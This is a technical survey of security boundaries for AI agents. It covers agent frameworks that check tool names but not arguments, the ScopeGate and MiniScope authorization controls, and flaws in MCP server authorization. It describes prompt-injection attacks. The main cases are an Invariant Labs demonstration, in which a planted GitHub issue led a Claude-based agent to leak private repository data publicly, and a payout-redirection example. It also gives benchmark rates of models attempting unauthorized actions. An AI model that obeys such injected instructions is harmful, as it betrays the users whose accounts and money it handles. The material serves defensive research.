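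CHERI does not check whether a request makes sense. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of developers who moved defense software to CHERI hardware, warns that CHERI does not prevent attacks based on flawed logic or improper access control, and that its protection against memory errors might give decision makers a false sense of security. CHERI can also turn a memory error into a denial of service, which may be dangerous if the software controls safety equipment.

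Unforgeable pointers also do not help if the trusted side gives away the wrong one. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) reports four ways around the boundaries between compartments in two operating systems adapted for CHERI, assuming that an attacker controls one library in a program. Some relied on a trusted service that loads libraries and gave out capabilities it should have kept, and others on capabilities left in memory that the program had used and not cleared. The processor worked as designed in every case. Chromium's 2025 handle flaw was similar because the renderer received its handle to the browser process in reply to a request rather than forging it.

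### Whose job is interface safety?

Developers of splitting tools often provide the isolation and assume that somebody else will add the checks. *SoK*, by Lefeuvre and colleagues, calls this assumption a widespread misconception. Its argument is about abstractions, its term for the programming tools that developers use to create compartments, call between them and share data. It discusses the underlying hardware or operating-system mechanism separately.

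Many checks need information that only the isolation layer has. Checking whether a pointer leads into the caller's memory requires a record of which memory belongs to which compartment, and enforcing an order of calls requires monitoring them. If the isolation tool does not use this information, a separate checking tool would have to reconstruct it. RLBox supports this argument because its automatic checks depend on the sandbox's location.

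The argument is limited, as *SoK* also recognizes, because preventing a confused deputy requires understanding what the program means, and more automatic tools capture less of that meaning. A tool can confirm that a username is properly formed text in the right part of memory, but it cannot check that the name matches an account record unless a programmer has specified that rule. The isolation layer can therefore take over checks on pointers, types and order, while the application must still enforce the rules about who may do what.

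### Repair by language model

Fixing hundreds of flaws by hand is slow, so Hu and colleagues are investigating whether a language model can do it. In their framework, which they describe as work in progress, ConfFuzz finds a flaw and a language model writes a patch. A validator repeats the attack with variations to check whether the patch works. If the patch fails, the model writes another using information about the failure. After a set number of failed attempts, the framework stops and writes a report for a human developer.

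Most of the design concerns what to tell the model. An ordinary request to fix a crash does not mention that half the program may be hostile, so the framework identifies the boundary and the component that the attacker controls, and supplies a record of how ConfFuzz caused the crash. It also classifies the corrupted data as a pointer, a simple value, a structure or an opaque handle, because each needs a different kind of check. Finally, it separates the functions that were running at the time of the crash into those that used the corrupted data and those that only passed it on. The model should place the patch in the trusted function that first uses the data or, if that function's source code is unavailable, in the last one that forwards it.

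Hu and colleagues tested this on one flaw in Apache, in which a hostile Markdown module corrupts a pointer inside the large request record. They ran each approach ten times.

| Approach | Patch in the intended function | Patch inside the hostile module |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with a simple request | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with a simple request | 20% | 50% |
| The full framework | 100% | 0% |

A patch inside the hostile module is useless because an attacker who controls the module can skip it. GPT-5 made that mistake in half its attempts, so the information about trust clearly helped. But the framework's rules define the intended function, and the experiment measures only where each model put the patch. Both models are also much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how a current model would do with a simple request.

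The patches solve only part of the problem. One of GPT-5's patches checked whether the pointer was null, which misses every other bad address. The framework's patch also checks whether the address is in use, but it relies on a function that Hu and colleagues assume exists. Even with that function, a pointer to real memory with corrupted contents would pass, a limitation they acknowledge and leave for later work. They also note that a check on a simple value can confirm that it is in the permitted range but not that it is correct.

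Hu and colleagues also place checks later than Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend. Checking data where it is first used avoids unnecessary work, but in Apache it protects only the logging function that crashed. Other functions receive the same request record and may use other corrupted fields. A check at the boundary would protect them all, but it may not be feasible to write one for a structure with more than 75 fields. Hu and colleagues say they may move the checks after testing more flaws. They have not finished the validator, and they plan to evaluate the whole framework on the more than 600 flaws from the ConfFuzz study.

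## Agent frameworks that check a tool's name but not its arguments

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that acts on the model's output, for example by sending an email or refunding a payment. The connection between the two is another boundary an attacker can send requests across. Developers often build this connection with a framework, a library that passes messages between the model and its tools, so a check missing from a popular framework may be missing from many agents.

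### From model output to tool call

A language model only generates text. To let it act, a developer registers functions as tools in an agent framework, which sends the model each tool's name, description and arguments along with the user's prompt. The model can then generate a tool call, which contains a tool's name and values for its arguments. The framework looks up the name in its table of tools, usually checks that the values have the right types, and runs the function. It adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates either another call or an answer for the user.

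*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a planner and an executor. The planner uses the model to turn the user's request into a plan of tool calls, and the executor carries out the plan. Some calls depend on earlier results. If the user asks for the latest message in every Slack channel, the executor first fetches the list of channels, and the model then converts that list into arguments for the calls that read the messages. Text from outside can therefore influence a later call. An attacker can exploit this by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read.

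### The planner as worker, the executor as monitor

The parts of an agent correspond closely to those of a program with privilege separation.

| Privilege separation | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Worker, which handles untrusted input | Planner, the model that reads emails, web pages and tool results |
| Monitor, which holds the rights | Executor, the software that holds the application's keys and runs its tools |
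| Request | Tool call |
| Table of permitted requests | List of registered tools |
| Check on a message's format | Check on the types of the arguments |
| Reply | Tool result |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) puts the trust boundary in the same place, with the framework and tools inside it and the model outside. The attacker in this threat model "controls content, not code". Zhu and colleagues go further and let the attacker choose the model, which is as pessimistic as the usual assumption that an intruder controls the worker. Such assumptions let the executor treat a harmful call the same way whether it comes from prompt injection, a backdoor from training or an ordinary mistake.

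An attacker has less control over a planner than over a captured OpenSSH worker. An attacker who exploits a bug in the worker can send any message, but planting text in an email only makes certain calls more likely. However, planting text doesn't require a bug in the program, only a way to get the text into the model's input.

### What the executor does not know

OpenSSH's monitor can check a request against its own records. Its table of requests is short and the same for every login, and whether a password is correct doesn't depend on what the user plans to do next.

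Whether an agent's request is valid depends on what its user wants. A $40 refund to a customer is correct if the shop's owner asked for it and theft if the instruction came from the customer's email, but the tool call can be identical in both cases. The owner asks in ordinary language, and the executor usually receives only the planner's interpretation, so a compromised planner can forge the request that would justify the refund.

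There are also far more possible requests. Zhu and colleagues collected 79 methods for Gmail, 184 for Zoom and 247 for Slack. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that least privilege is hard to achieve for general-purpose agents because their tasks vary, arrive in natural language and often combine several systems. Developers also can't rely on the planner to choose the least powerful tool that works. The paper cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

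Agent frameworks also have to respond to bad requests differently from OpenSSH. A normal OpenSSH worker never sends a forbidden request, so the monitor terminates when it receives one. A model, however, may invent a tool name by mistake. The LlamaIndex framework only sends the model a message that the tool does not exist. This allows an agent to recover from a mistake, but also allows one under an attacker's influence to try again.

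### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. "Capability gating" determines which tools an agent can use at all. ("Capability" here means an ability, not the unforgeable ticket that Hardy proposed.) Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its argument values, is allowed for the current user and session.

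A type check can reject a number where the tool requires text, but it accepts every properly formed account number, including the attacker's, so it does not replace the second control.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which a developer can apply least privilege: the tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the values of the arguments, the amount of data returned to the model, and the authority one agent passes to another. Limiting the tool list covers only the first level.

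Descriptions of agents sometimes present the missing control as standard. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a permission check before tool execution in its general account of how an agent works. Mellafe Zuvic looked for that check in the source code of real frameworks.

### The June 2026 audit

The audit covered two general frameworks, LangChain (treated as one system with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, as well as the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic pinned each system to particular commits (saved states of the source code) so that others could examine the same lines.

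| Software | Audited version |
|---|---|
| LangChain | commit 00ad96c |
| LangGraph | commit bdb323e |
| LlamaIndex | version 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 |

All three audited frameworks limit which tools the model can use, but by default none runs a deterministic, fail-closed authorization check on the actual argument values before a call takes effect. A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same input, and a fail-closed check blocks the call if something goes wrong or no rule applies.

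LangChain parses the model's output into a tool name and input, looks up the name in a table and runs the tool. LangGraph works similarly. Their shared code generally checks the input's shape, but nothing between that check and the tool applies a policy to the values. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop it.

LlamaIndex also builds a table of tools by name, checks that the requested name is in it, and calls the tool with whatever arguments the model supplied.

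The Stripe toolkit matters most because it handles money. It has a list of allowed actions, and its Stripe key may have limited permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values from the model. Mellafe Zuvic did not audit Stripe's remote server, which may apply further checks.

The paper presents these findings as a design that the frameworks' makers document, not as vulnerabilities, and it does not request CVE numbers for them. The design leaves authorization to the integrator, the developer who builds an application with the framework. The application becomes a confused deputy if the integrator gives the agent a tool that can do damage and relies on the default behavior.

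### One payout call, two outcomes

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrates the gap with a merchant's payment agent. One of its tools changes the bank account that receives the merchant's income, and another issues refunds. The tools are real LangChain tools, but the merchant's systems behind them are a mock-up.

The demonstration assumes that the attack on the model has already succeeded. It replaces the model with a fixed output containing a request to change the payout account to the attacker's. This makes the result repeatable and separates the framework's behavior from how easily a model is fooled.

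By default, LangChain runs the tool because its name is in the table and the account number is valid text. The mock merchant's income then goes to the attacker. A companion test with LlamaIndex shows the same gap.

In the second run, the same call first passes through a separate check called ScopeGate. The merchant's operator has given ScopeGate a list of approved payout accounts containing only the merchant's own. The attacker's account is not on the list, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.

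As with Hardy's compiler, the program has the authority to act and the requester chooses the target. The framework treats the model's choice of account as permission to use that account.

### How often models attempt such calls

The gap matters because models sometimes generate unauthorized calls. A companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models on injected text that presents a harmful action as a step toward finishing the user's task. The rates below are the shares of trials in which a model attempted an unauthorized action. The test environment blocked these actions, so the rates do not measure successful theft.

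| Group | Mean rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cheaper models | 0.603 | GPT-4o mini 1.000, GLM-4.5-Air 1.000, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.980 |
| 15 flagship models | 0.189 | GLM-5.2 0.087, Gemini 3.1 Pro preview 0.000 |

The cheaper models attempted unauthorized actions about 3.2 times as often as the more expensive ones. This is a concern because cheaper models are attractive for agents that handle many requests, although the benchmark has no data on which models companies use. Both groups included models with unusually high rates, and the source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the means.

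In separate paired tests, presenting the action as part of the task instead of using a crude injection raised the rate from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7 and from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large. For Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, the rate rose from 0.320 to 0.520 in English but fell from 0.240 to 0.040 in Spanish, possibly because of how the test parsed the model's output.

These figures come from one author's collection of single-turn scenarios, and stronger models have appeared since. They are good evidence that a developer cannot assume a model will refuse, but they don't reliably indicate how often a particular agent would fail in use. The result of zero for one flagship model applies only to these scenarios, and an attacker can write others.

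### How ScopeGate decides

ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools and applies these rules in order, without using a language model:

1. The tool must be in the operator's policy.
2. If the policy has a list of approved values for an argument, the value must be on it.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool requires an idempotency key, a trusted part of the application must have supplied one. This is a unique label that helps prevent the same action from happening twice.

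ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every rule, and treats any error as a denial.

According to Mellafe Zuvic, no part of the policy may come from a model's output, including when the operator first writes it, and the policy may not change during a conversation. If a prompt injection could add an account to the approved list, ScopeGate would compare the attacker's account with a list the attacker had edited, much as OpenSSH's monitor in 2015 relied on a username that the worker could overwrite.

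Mellafe Zuvic tested the control in several ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the rules | All denied |
| 40 rounds with a model that adapted its attempts to the reasons for each denial | 29 unauthorized calls, all denied; 9 malformed attempts; 2 legitimate calls, both allowed |
| 10 legitimate calls by two cheaper models | All allowed |
| 10 trials of a payment scenario with Latam-GPT | 10 unauthorized payout calls, all denied |

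The prepared attempts exposed a bug in an early prototype, which rejected amounts greater than the ceiling. NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results, passed this check because testing whether NaN is greater than any number returns false. The current version requires the amount to be within the range, so it rejects NaN. A check is code that reads hostile input, and this one failed on a value its programmer had not considered, much as Chromium's check failed on special Windows handles.

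### What a list of approved values cannot express

ScopeGate and its tests have the same designer, and the tests did not use a real payment service. When the attacker's account is not on the list, the comparison denies the call every time, so ten trials of the payment scenario mostly measure Latam-GPT's behavior. The ten legitimate calls are too few to show that the control rarely denies legitimate calls. If it wrongly denied one in five, ten independent calls would still show no errors about 11% of the time.

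Fixed lists work well for a payout account, which a merchant seldom changes, but less well for an agent that pays new suppliers or writes to new customers. Such an agent constantly needs values that nobody has approved in advance, so the operator must either keep updating the list or leave the argument unrestricted. ScopeGate denies any tool the operator forgot to list, but in the published algorithm an argument with no list passes unchecked unless it is a payment amount.

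ScopeGate clearly shows where the check belongs, but only partly what it should contain. Its algorithm checks each argument separately, so it can require that a customer and a payment each be on a list, but not that this customer made this payment. Apart from the idempotency key, it uses no information about the session, so it cannot distinguish two users who share a policy. A support agent could refund one customer at another's request, as long as both were approved and the amount was under the ceiling. The operator could avoid this with a separate policy for each user or session, but would need a trusted source for the values.

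### What the framework makers provide

The makers of these frameworks do not claim that a tool list is enough. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to grant few permissions and to assume that a model may use its access in any way those permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, for example, they should assume that the model may delete data. Privilege separation rests on the same assumption, but LangChain's advice makes the developer responsible for acting on it.

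LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an optional component that pauses a tool call until a person approves, edits or rejects it or, for tools that prompt the user with a question, supplies the answer. The developer lists the tools that need review, and the rest run without a pause. In newer versions, the developer can also write a condition on the arguments so that only certain calls to a tool pause. LangChain also lets developers put rule-based checks around tool calls. Integrators can therefore build per-call authorization in LangChain (Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges this for human approval), but they have to know that it is necessary.

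When an agent resumes after a pause for review, LangChain re-evaluates the optional condition that developers can set to decide whether a call needs review. If the condition no longer requires review, LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection, and runs the tool. The condition therefore needs to give the same result every time for the same call. If it depends on the time of day or a changing account balance, a rejected call could still run.

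LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* puts the confirmation inside the tool, where the tool's author writes code that asks a question and waits for a reply before doing anything dangerous. A model cannot bypass this code by calling the tool in an unexpected way, but each author has to remember to include it. The documentation also suggests that another agent could supply the reply, which would return the decision to a language model.

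Stripe offers more control, partly because it runs the payment service as well as the toolkit. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that a developer can give an agent a key with "none", "read" or "write" permission for each type of data. These settings can limit the agent to issuing refunds, for example, but cannot restrict the amount or the recipient.

Stripe applies further controls on its own servers. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server that agents can use directly, in which a single tool for writing data covers many operations, from editing a product to creating a refund. A list of tool names is nearly useless for telling these operations apart. Stripe therefore requires a person to confirm refunds and several kinds of money transfer in its Dashboard when an agent acts with that person's credentials. Its documentation says that confirmation "depends on the action,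 not only the tool name". Stripe also advises users to turn on approval in the program that runs the agent.

Agents with their own keys are subject to approval rules. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists default rules for these keys that cover actions such as refunds, payouts, outgoing payments and currency conversions. An administrator can change or delete the defaults, or add conditions, such as requiring approval only above a certain amount. Stripe's agent server has accepted only these keys or a user's own login since the beginning of December 2026, under a deadline Stripe had announced.

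Stripe's documentation is inconsistent about whether the default rules would cover the change of payout account in Mellafe Zuvic's example. *API keys* mentions "account configuration changes" among the actions the default rules cover, but the list in the approvals guide omits them. According to the guide, an administrator can require approval for any change to a bank account.

### Whose job is the check?

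The framework makers have a good reason to leave the policy to integrators. LangChain's developers cannot know which bank accounts belong to a merchant or how large a normal refund is. If the framework denied every tool call not covered by a rule, every new project would start with an agent that could not call any tools.

A framework can require integrators to write a validation rule without supplying one itself, as RLBox does for data from isolated libraries. An agent framework could refuse to run any tool marked as able to spend money or delete data until the integrator had written a rule for its arguments. Some integrators would write a rule that allows everything, but reviewers could find such a rule by searching, which is easier than noticing a missing check.

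OpenAI tells agent developers to put validation next to any tool that has side effects. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists it as a mistake to rely on the agent's judgment about a tool call without an independent check.

### MiniScope: permissions from the services themselves

Writing rules for hundreds of tools takes time and expertise, so Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope to derive the rules automatically. It uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application access a user's account without the user's password. A service that supports OAuth divides access into scopes, each permitting certain methods, such as reading calendar events. MiniScope takes these scopes from the service's public documentation and arranges them in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if the first permits all of the second's methods and more.

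The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that allows every call in it. Picking the narrowest scope for each call can produce a larger set than necessary. If one call works with scope A or a slightly broader scope B, and another works only with B, the agent would get both A and B, although B alone would be enough. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

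MiniScope instead chooses the scopes that together permit every planned call while minimizing the total number of methods permitted, counting a method once for each chosen scope that permits it. It then asks the user to approve any scope the agent does not yet have. The user can grant approval for one use, for the session or permanently. MiniScope holds the user's real credentials and adds them to a tool call only if the granted scopes permit that call.

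In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets permission to read messages. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then has to ask the user for full access to the mailbox, so the user can see that something is wrong and refuse.

In tests on ten real applications, using requests written by a language model, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the proprietary models found the best set 70–83% of the time and the open models 20–34%. They also applied MiniScope to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that permit 50 methods when 32 would have been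 enough.

The optimization finds the minimum set of scopes for a plan that comes from the untrusted planner, so only the user can notice a step that does not belong there. Counting methods treats them all as equally dangerous, so a scope with three methods that delete data counts as less privilege than one with ten that only read it, though Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost models. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that they do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. If two sets of scopes tie, something other than least privilege has to decide between them.

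MiniScope would not stop the payout attack if the agent already had permission to change payout accounts. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use the same tool with different arguments, or another tool covered by the same permission.

| | Framework default | MiniScope | ScopeGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Tool name and usually argument types | Whether a granted scope permits the method | Tool name, listed values and amounts |
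| Who supplies the rules | The integrator, through the tool list | The service's documentation and the user | The operator |
| Deleting email when the user has approved only reading | Runs if the tool is available | Stops | Runs if the policy includes the tool and its values pass |
| Paying an attacker through a permitted tool | Runs | Runs | Stops if the account has a list of approved values |

MiniScope and ScopeGate therefore complement each other, and a developer could use both. Neither can determine whether a permitted call is right for the task. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a system may allow a call even when the evidence behind it is outdated or of unknown origin.

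Zhu and colleagues suggest that MiniScope could also read the arguments in the agent's plan. If the plan sends a Slack message to one channel, the permission could cover only that channel. They left this optional because users would have to approve many more requests. In their three-month simulation of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests already needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. People who see too many prompts may start approving them without reading.

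## Tool servers that act with their own credentials

Many agents send their tool calls to a tool server, a separate program that another company may have written and may run on its own machines. The usual standard for this connection is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and later donated to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software development kits.

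A tool server often holds its own passwords and keys for databases and online accounts, so it is a monitor too. Like Chromium's browser process, it may take requests from many sources, which here are applications acting for different people. It has to identify the caller before it can check whether a call is allowed.

### Clients, servers and access tokens

The application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor, contains an MCP client, which connects to servers and passes on the model's tool calls. A local server runs on the user's own computer. A remote server receives calls over the web and can use OAuth to find out who is calling. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), sets out the steps:

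1. The client contacts the server, which refuses the request and names its authorization server, the service that issues access tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, registering first if necessary.
3. The client opens the user's browser, where the user logs in and agrees to give the client access.
4. The authorization server sends a short-lived code to the client's return address.
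5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

An access token is a piece of text that lets anyone who has it, including a thief who copies it, use a service within certain limits. An extra safeguard called PKCE protects the code in step 4. The client generates a one-time secret, sends only a hash of it in step 3, and reveals the secret in step 5, so a thief can't use a stolen code without the secret.

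All of this is optional in MCP. Under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment (the settings a program receives when it starts) instead of using this procedure.

### More authority than the caller

A remote server usually needs another service to do its work. A server for a note-taking service, for instance, needs access to the user's notes. The user therefore grants the client access to the server and grants the server access to the notes. Only the second grant is visible to the note-taking service. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that such services authorize requests by the server's identity and have no information about which agent prompted a request or why.

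One reason the server can do more than its caller is that its credential may be too broad for its job. *MAP* (2026) gives the example of a server that should only read a database for reports but logs in with an account that can also change or delete data, perhaps because several services share that account. The model's arguments influence the database commands the server generates, and the database accepts any command the account allows. *MAP* examined 272 public code repositories for servers of this kind and found credentials written directly into 46.

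The credential may also belong to someone other than the caller. Huang and colleagues describe this problem, which they call caller identity confusion, in servers that obtain authorization once, store it, and use it for every later call without checking who is calling. If such a server is reachable over a network, a stranger can act through the first user's account without stealing a credential.

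### Proxies that share one identity

MCP's own guidance describes a subtler case. Suppose a company runs an MCP server as a proxy between agents and a calendar service. The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the calendar service, whichever agent is making the request. It also lets any client register automatically, because its operator cannot know in advance which chat programs and code editors will connect.

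A user connects a trusted agent to the proxy and approves the proxy on the calendar service's consent page. The calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser that records the approval. Later, an attacker registers their own client with the proxy and persuades the user to open a link that starts a new authorization. The calendar service recognizes the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page. The proxy then sends its authorization code to the attacker's return address, and the attacker can use the calendar as that user.

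The user consented, but to a different client. The calendar service cannot distinguish the two clients because both use the proxy's ID, and the proxy never asked the user to approve this one. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the misused authority is the user's consent rather than a license to write files.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires such a proxy to ask for the user's consent itself before sending the user to the other service. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result, which must exactly match the registered address. The order of steps matters, as it did in OpenSSH, because the proxy uses a cookie to recognize the user's browser when it returns from the other service. If the proxy sets that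 cookie before the user approves, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

### Why a server may not pass a token on

The easiest way to build a proxy is to accept whatever token the client sends and forward it to the service behind it. The guidance calls this token passthrough, and the specification forbids it.

The proxy accepts tokens that were not issued for it, so an attacker who had obtained a user's token for an unrelated service could present it to the proxy. Forwarding makes this worse, because the service that receives the request may accept the token as if the proxy had already checked it, or may treat the request as the proxy's own. Passthrough also lets clients avoid limits that depend on which service a token was issued for, such as a cap on requests. After an incident, the logs may attribute requests to the wrong party.

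MCP addresses this by binding each token to its intended recipient. The client must name the server it wants to use, both when it requests authorization and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server can then record that name in the token as its "audience", and the MCP server must reject any token issued for a different recipient. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* adds that if the MCP server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token from that service's authorization server.

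This binding prevents a dishonest server that receives a user's token from using it elsewhere, and an honest server will reject a token taken from elsewhere. But the authorization server has to support the binding, and the audience named in the token has to be specific enough. The name was too general in MCP's public registry, a catalog of servers. Vulners lists a flaw, CVE-2026-44428, in which the registry's login tokens named the same audience for every copy of the registry software, so nothing in a token tied it to the copy the user meant to reach.

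Binding a token to an audience also doesn't stop an attacker who steals it from the intended server from using it there, and a token with the right audience doesn't show whether the user wants a particular call.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. In March 2025, MCP added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June, it began requiring clients to name the server each token was intended for. The stated aim of this recipient binding was to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

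The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol lets a server ask for further permissions as needed, which the maintainers list among that version's major changes. A client can start with permission to read files and request permission to write only when a call needs it. As with MiniScope, an agent that has read hostile text can trigger such a request, and the user has to notice that the request makes no sense.

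The latest version dates from July 2026, and the maintainers' announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists several fixes. Clients must now check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one. Otherwise, because a client deals with many authorization servers, a hostile one could trick it into handing over a code from an honest one. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends the attacker the secret along with the code. Clients may no longer use credentials from one authorization server at another. The maintainers also deprecated automatic client registration, although it still works. Its replacement is for a client to identify itself by the web address of a document describing the client.

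The same version removed sessions, which had let a server remember a client between requests. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping cart, now gives the model a handle, and the model returns it as an ordinary argument. The handle is an opaque reference like the ones Privtrans uses, but the model, the least trusted part of the system, can read it and might be induced to reveal it. The guidance therefore says that a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The server should store the cart under both the handle and the user's ID, taking the ID from the verified token and never from the client. OpenSSH's monitor had a flaw in 2015 because it accepted a user's identity from the worker.

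Another change puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a gateway in front of the server can authorize calls by name without opening the message. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only the headers authorizes calls without checking their arguments, as did the agent frameworks Mellafe Zuvic audited.

### What researchers found in deployed servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer to how many servers follow these rules. They found candidates through two search engines that index machines on the internet, sent each one an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that replied properly.

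| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the first row is less alarming than it looks. But one was a company's server meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

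They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Does not insist on PKCE, or accepts a weak form of it | 81 |
| Does not show the user the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
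| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |

Of the 119 servers, 81 were also clients of another service, so the proxy problem could arise in them. Seven of these put the client's return address in a value that passed through the user's browser and did not check whether anyone had altered it, so an attacker could change the address and receive the code. Zhou and colleagues recommend sending an opaque reference instead of the address.

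The study found a flaw in every server it tested, but the way those 119 servers were chosen means they cannot represent the other 2,309. The tests required automatic registration, so all 119 servers had it, and the most common flaw is a fault in automatic registration. Zhou and colleagues also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, which are probably among the better protected. Even when a server accepts any return address, an attacker still has to get a user to approve the request. That flaw is real, though, and seven of the nine CVE numbers the study obtained are for it.

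Other surveys give very different figures. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the open internet, and 380 of them (91.8%) had no OAuth. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) drew 179 addresses from two public registries and found that 94.6% of the servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth with PKCE. The two results are compatible because a scan of the internet finds forgotten experiments, whereas a registry lists servers that somebody wants others to use. Some hosting platforms also handle the login before a request reaches the server's own code, and developers seem to get authentication right mostly when the platform does it for them.

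These surveys concern how a caller gains access, while Huang and colleagues studied what happens afterwards. They analyzed 6,137 servers to see whether each sensitive operation was authorized for the caller who triggered it. In 2,846 (46.4%), authorization was missing, or the server stored it and reused it for later calls. The figure counts a pattern in the code, and how dangerous that pattern is depends on how people run the server. A server that one person uses on a laptop with one agent can reuse its authorization harmlessly, but the same code on a shared machine lets other callers use it. Among 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight in which authentication faults could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

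### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

A server can follow every rule about tokens and still give private data to a stranger. Two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed this in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), using the official MCP server of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. In their example, a user has connected the Claude Desktop application to a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one, where anyone may file an issue (a bug report or request).

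The researchers, playing the attacker, filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for an agent. Then, playing the user, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, followed the planted instructions. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone could see it. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The researchers had set up the account for this test, so nobody was harmed.

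Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

The user had authorized the connection, and GitHub's server used that access only for operations the authorization covered. Invariant Labs calls the problem "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" and says that GitHub could not solve it alone by changing the server. Invariant Labs sells tools for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the case supports it because the server receives the same call whether the user or an attacker wanted it made.

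### Two deputies

The proxy and the GitHub agent are both confused deputies, but they are confused about different things.

| | The server misjudges its client | The model misjudges whose instructions to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A proxy uses consent given for one client on behalf of another | An agent obeys an issue that a stranger wrote |
| What the attacker needs | A way to send the server requests | A way to put text where the agent will read it |
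| The token | Obtained without proper consent, meant for another service, or missing | Valid, and used by the right client |
| What token rules can do | Prevent the attack | Limit what it can reach |

Per-client consent, recipient binding and the ban on passthrough help a server determine which client is calling, for which user, and whether the token was meant for this server. In the GitHub demonstration, a legitimate client was calling for a legitimate user with a token meant for the server.

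With a token limited to the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to leak. But a programmer who works on both public and private repositories will want help with both, and switching tokens between tasks is a nuisance.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) accept that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. Their post on tool annotations uses the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session, though GitHub's server creates all three conditions by itself. Annotations, which let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, could help a client notice the combination, but the maintainers stress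 that they are only hints. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

### GitHub's response

GitHub has added several protections since the demonstration. In August 2025 it began scanning what the agent sends for secrets such as passwords and keys. GitHub (2025) warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, which would include a salary or a plan to move abroad.

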